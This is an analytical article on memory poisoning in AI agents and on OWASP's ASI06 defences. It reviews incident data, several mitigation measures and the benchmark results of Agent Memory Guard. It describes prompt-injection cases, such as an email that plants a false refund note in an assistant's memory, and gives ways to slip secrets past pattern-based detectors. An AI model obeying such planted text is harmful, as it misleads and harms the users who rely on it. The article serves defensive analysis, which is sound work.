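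### What incident counts can say about frequency

OWASP's tracker has applied ASI06 more broadly in other cases. EchoLeak, a flaw reported in May 2025, let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential files and messages. OWASP mapped it to goal manipulation in autumn 2025, and the tracker later added ASI06. The tracker also applies the tag to a case where text in a public GitHub issue led a coding agent to leak private code. Its descriptions of the two cases mention nothing that stayed in memory after the task, so a count of ASI06 tags would include some ordinary prompt injections.

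The largest relevant collection of incidents was gathered for the 2026 LLM Top 10. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP's project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. About 86% of the records (6,639) had enough detail to be sorted. Memory poisoning incidents can't be counted from the categories because the 2026 list treats persistence in memory as part of prompt injection.

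Prompt injection was so rare in these records that, according to Invicti, it would have dropped out of the top ten on the data alone. It stayed first because the practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking. OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect", in which well-known attacks meet stronger defences and fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be true of prompt injection in general, but memory poisoning may also go unreported because the delay before a planted memory takes effect keeps victims from noticing the attack.

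Other collections mix different kinds of event. The OECD's monitor lists Rehberger's test on Gemini under the headline *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). A public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, tags its entries with OWASP's categories but combines real attacks with software flaws and research demonstrations. It also has an entry for each test in a vulnerability scanner, so counting its ASI06 entries would not give the number of attacks.

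Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), last updated in September, is better suited to the question because it maps its records to the agentic Top 10 and marks separately whether each incident occurred in the wild and whether it harmed a real party. But Enkrypt AI cautions that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked", and it does not estimate how often deployed agents suffer incidents of any kind.

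## What defences does OWASP recommend, and where do they fall short?

OWASP's advice on protecting memory comes in two lists. Playbook 2 of OWASP's taxonomy contains about twenty measures against memory poisoning (T1) and cascading hallucination (T5). ASI06 has nine guidelines, which Velida quotes and applies one by one to Biotrackr, a health-tracking side project whose chat agent stores its conversations. The table combines the two lists, roughly in the order the measures apply as a note passes through an agent's memory.

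| Measure | Playbook 2 | ASI06 |
|---|---|---|
| Check before writing | Scan new entries; validate them with other agents or outside sources; "truth-check" them | Scan new entries and model outputs, using rules and AI |
| Isolate | Separate sessions; retrieve only what the task needs | Separate sessions, subject areas and customers; limit access by task |
| Record provenance | Name a source for every update; track how knowledge evolved | Name a source for every update; keep the agent's own outputs from returning automatically |
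| Limit retention | Set limits by sensitivity | Set limits by sensitivity; expire unverified entries |
| Weight retrieval by trust | Keep low-trust inputs out of decisions | Score entries and let scores decay; require two factors for high-impact memories |
| Detect anomalies | Watch updates, access and rates of rewriting | Watch for suspicious updates or frequencies |
| Roll back | Keep snapshots and versions | Keep snapshots and versions; quarantine suspect entries |

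ASI06 also calls for encryption and for least-privilege access, where each component can reach only the data it needs. These measures keep intruders out of the memory store, but they don't stop the false note in the hotel's email, because the travel assistant has permission to write to its own memory and saves the note itself.

In November 2026, OWASP released a broader guide, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, which covers architecture, identity and access, runtime protection, supply chains and testing. In its summary of the guide, OWASP does not single out memory or announce any change to the nine guidelines.

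### Checking a note before the agent saves it

A scan has to cover every channel into memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels, along with nine weaknesses in models, system prompts and software that let attackers exploit them.

Biotrackr saves messages without scanning them. Because they all pass through one piece of code, a scan would be easy to add, and Velida offers a sample. It looks for stock phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, the word "system" followed by a colon, and mentions of credit cards or social security numbers. In the travel assistant, this scan would flag an employee's request to pay with the company credit card but let through the statement that a hotel refunds prepaid bookings. Velida suggests the software could save suspicious messages and mark them for review instead of rejecting them. That loses less useful information,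 but somebody then has to read the harmless messages that the scan flags.

Only someone who knows the hotel's terms can tell that the refund note is false. For this problem, OWASP recommends "probabilistic truth-checking", which appears in all three steps of Playbook 2. OWASP doesn't give a method for the check or explain how to calculate the probability or how high it should be. A developer could have the software check the refund note against the hotel's terms. If a note claims that the employee always wants a quiet room, the software has nothing to look up and would have to ask the employee.

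The playbook's third step compares new knowledge with "previously established facts". If a false note is already in memory, the assistant might reject the hotel's real terms because they contradict it. Playbook 2 also calls for validation by several agents and by outside sources before a memory persists across sessions. A second agent running on the same model and reading the same email could easily make the same mistake, so checking an outside source is more valuable. OWASP acknowledges in its entry on T5 that both human oversight and secondary validation of AI-generated knowledge are hard to scale.

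Playbook 2's "cryptographic validation" can detect changes to a saved entry, but it cannot show that the entry is true. When software saves an entry, it can compute a short fingerprint of the text, known as a hash, and any later change to the text will produce a different hash. A digital signature also shows which key-holder approved the text. If the assistant hashes the false refund note in March, the note will still match its hash in May. Hashes would be more useful against an attack like MemoryTrap, in which a script overwrote memory files directly, as long as the script could not replace the hashes too.

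The ASI06 co-lead, writing for OWASP, called Anthropic's removal of user memories from the system prompt "the right fix for the path we found". Neither list includes a measure like this, although giving memory less authority could limit the damage from any false note that passes the checks.

### Agent Memory Guard and its test results

Agent Memory Guard, OWASP's reference implementation for ASI06, turns several of these measures into code. A developer can mark entries such as the user's identity as immutable, and the tool uses hashes to detect changes to them. Other detectors look for typical prompt-injection wording, secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and abnormal size. The project's documentation also lists a detector for entries that change unusually fast. The developer's policy file determines whether the tool allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks what it finds.

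Help Net Security reports that, in the project's own benchmark, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks and wrongly flagged none of 15 harmless samples, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. It missed two access credentials that were slightly too long to match its patterns, and a 58,913-byte entry just under the size limit.

The zero false-alarm rate is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 samples. A tool that wrongly flagged 18% of legitimate entries would still flag none of the 15 about one time in twenty. The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation, because the tests covered prompt injection, tampering with protected entries, leaked data and abnormal size. A short, polite falsehood about refunds has few of the features that detectors for those attacks check for.

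The tool's code is open, so attackers can also read its rules. They can get a secret past the pattern matching by encoding it or replacing letters with lookalikes. Knowing the rule for protected entries doesn't help them in the same way, because the tool checks which entry someone is trying to change, regardless of the wording. Project leader Vaishnavi Gudur calls the current rule-based detectors "a first layer" and expects teams facing greater threats to add others.

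The project's post announcing version 0.3.0 reports a 94.2% detection rate on another benchmark, AgentThreatBench, with machine learning turned on. It gives no false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell whether catching more attacks also means blocking more legitimate notes. The documentation for the earlier version 0.2.2 lists protection for vector stores as a future feature, which suggests that version offered little protection against the RAG poisoning that ASI06 emphasises.

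Prediction Guard, which sells safeguards for AI agents, reported in *Red Teaming Agentic AI* that its own product blocked only 33% of attacks in the ASI06 category and the same share in the cascading failures category. The company describes these as structural risks and points out that certain agents store and index memory in unusual ways. A vendor has little reason to understate its own performance, but the result comes from one product at one time. It can't be compared directly with Agent Memory Guard's 92.5% because the attacks were different.

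### Keeping memories apart

Isolating users works well against attacks that cross from one user to another, such as MINJA. But it does not protect the employee who receives the hotel's email, because the assistant saves the false note in that employee's own memory.

Both lists also include restricting an agent to memories relevant to its current task. This could keep the refund note out of a train booking, but the note is relevant to a hotel booking, where the attacker wants it to appear.

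Biotrackr gives each conversation its own database partition, and the agent starts with an empty context unless the user reopens an old conversation. However, it also temporarily caches results from its data tools. The label on each cached result contains a date but no session identifier, so one session can receive a result that another fetched. Velida accepts this in a single-user project and shows how to fix it by adding the session identifier to the label. In a product with many users, a shared cache could undo some of the isolation in the main database.

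### Recording where a note came from

A useful provenance record for the refund note would name the hotel's email, its sender and the session in which the assistant read it. Biotrackr records less, saving each message with a time, a role (user or assistant) and the names of any tools the assistant called. An investigator could see that the assistant had called a tool before making a claim, but not which part of the result it had relied on.

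Even a correct record of an instruction's source can mislead. If the instruction came from one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied, the software would list the user as the source, although the user did not write it.

ASI06 also has a rule against automatically feeding an agent's own outputs back into trusted memory, a danger OWASP calls "bootstrap poisoning". OWASP's autumn draft lacked this rule. An agent can still save its outputs. For example, a developer could store the assistant's April record of a "refundable" booking as unverified until the hotel's booking system confirms the terms. The restriction makes an agent's memory less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from records of the agent's own work.

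Velida thinks Biotrackr follows this rule by design, since it does not save raw tool results and the agent cannot rewrite its own system prompt. But Biotrackr does save the assistant's replies, which re-enter the context when a user reopens the conversation. Velida acknowledges this gap and gives the example of an earlier reply containing an instruction to always recommend fasting. Leaving out raw tool results reduces the outside text in memory, but a reply that summarises a poisoned result can still include the false claim.

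### Letting memories expire and weighting them by trust

Retention limits shorten how long a false note can do harm. Biotrackr has no expiry date for conversations, and Velida recommends deleting them after 90 days. That would be too late to stop a note planted in March from affecting a booking in May.

ASI06 also recommends trust scores that fall over time. Velida's sample code, which is not part of Biotrackr, starts each message at a score of $T_0$, normally 1, and reduces it with age:

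$$T(t)=T_0\,e^{-0.01t}$$

where $t$ is the age in days. The software drops a message when its score falls below 0.5, unless a person has verified it. A message that starts fully trusted therefore lasts

$$t=\frac{\ln 2}{0.01}\approx 69\text{ days}$$

A false note saved on 10 March would still score 0.54 on 10 May. A true but unverified note about quiet rooms would disappear on the same schedule, because the formula depends only on age. Faster decay would remove the false note sooner, but also the employee's real preferences.

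Before an agent may use a memory that could have serious effects, ASI06 requires two factors, such as a provenance score and a tag showing that a person has verified the entry. A false memory with a high score would then need human approval too. Velida's sample weakens this test. It requires a trust score of at least 0.7, plus either human verification or an age of less than 24 hours. New messages start with a trust score of 1, so a newly planted one passes both checks without human review.

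The two samples also work badly together. If a developer applied the decay first and then the two-factor check, a human-verified memory would fall below the 0.7 threshold after about 36 days and fail, while an unverified false memory from that morning would pass under the 24-hour exception. Exempting verified entries from decay would fix the first problem, and removing the exception would fix the second.

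Trust can also affect the order in which the software retrieves entries. In the earlier example, planted notes took four of the top five places. Suppose the software multiplies similarity by trust, giving unverified email content a trust of 0.5 and confirmed entries a trust of 1. The planted notes then score 0.50 or less. The two honest refund notes keep their scores of 0.97 and 0.93, and three confirmed notes about hotel rooms, at 0.71 each, fill the remaining places. But if the memory manager had recorded the planted claims as confirmed statements from the employee, they would keep their original scores and take four places again.

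A commenter on the Agent Memory Guard announcement proposes decay based on use, where an entry loses importance unless the agent keeps referring to it. The commenter expects poisoned entries to fade within hours because legitimate use will not reinforce them. That may work for a note that rarely matches a request, but it is doubtful for the refund note, which the assistant would use, and so reinforce, whenever the employee asked about hotel refunds.

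### Noticing that something is wrong

OWASP recommends monitoring memory for unexpected changes, unusual rewrite rates and odd access patterns. These checks suit attacks that generate a lot of activity. Velida's sample alert, for instance, flags conversations with more than 100 messages. But the hotel's email causes a single write during an ordinary task, and later retrievals look normal because they happen when the employee asks about hotels.

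The autumn draft of ASI06 separately recommended looking for slow changes in an agent's behaviour, goals or plans, though none of the nine published guidelines is devoted to this. Such monitoring might reveal that the assistant had started booking more prepaid rooms, but a genuine change in company policy could also be the cause. A person would still have to investigate the reason, which is easier if the software has recorded which memories it loaded for each booking.

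### Rolling back without losing everything

Suppose the assistant saves ten notes a day and the software takes a snapshot every night. The false refund note enters memory on day 3. On day 8, the assistant combines it with four accurate notes in a summary of the hotel. On day 12, it relies on the summary to book a prepaid room and records the booking as refundable. The employee discovers the error at the end of day 20.

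The last clean snapshot is from day 2, because every later one contains at least the false note. Restoring it deletes all 180 notes saved from day 3 to day 20, including the three bad entries and 177 sound ones. Restoring the snapshot from day 19 would lose only one day's work, but it contains the false note, the summary and the booking record. If the software kept snapshots for only two weeks, it would no longer have a clean one.

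With good provenance records, the company can keep the 177 sound notes. An administrator starts with the false note and traces what the assistant derived from it. The software then deletes the false note and rebuilds the day 8 summary from its four sound sources. The booking did happen, so its record stays and only the refund terms need correcting.

This approach depends on complete records. Schneider, in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, describes an agent that stores email summaries for several weeks without recording their provenance. Anyone cleaning up its memory would have to search it by hand or restore an old snapshot.

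Recording derivations is also hard, because the software can log which notes it loaded but not which ones influenced the model. A cautious developer could record everything in the context window as a source. Tracing a false note would then find more of the entries it poisoned, but also many unaffected entries written while it was loaded.

Playbook 2 recommends "AI-generated memory snapshots" without explaining the phrase. If it means that a model summarises the memory, the summary could omit details an investigator needs. An exact copy made by ordinary software would be safer. Agent Memory Guard can take and restore snapshots, and its documentation shows one labelled "known-good". The developer supplies that label, so its reliability depends on how well the developer checked the memory first.

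Restoring memory does not cancel the prepaid room or recover a file the assistant has already sent. It also leaves the hotel's email in the employee's inbox, where the assistant could read it again and save the same false note on day 21.
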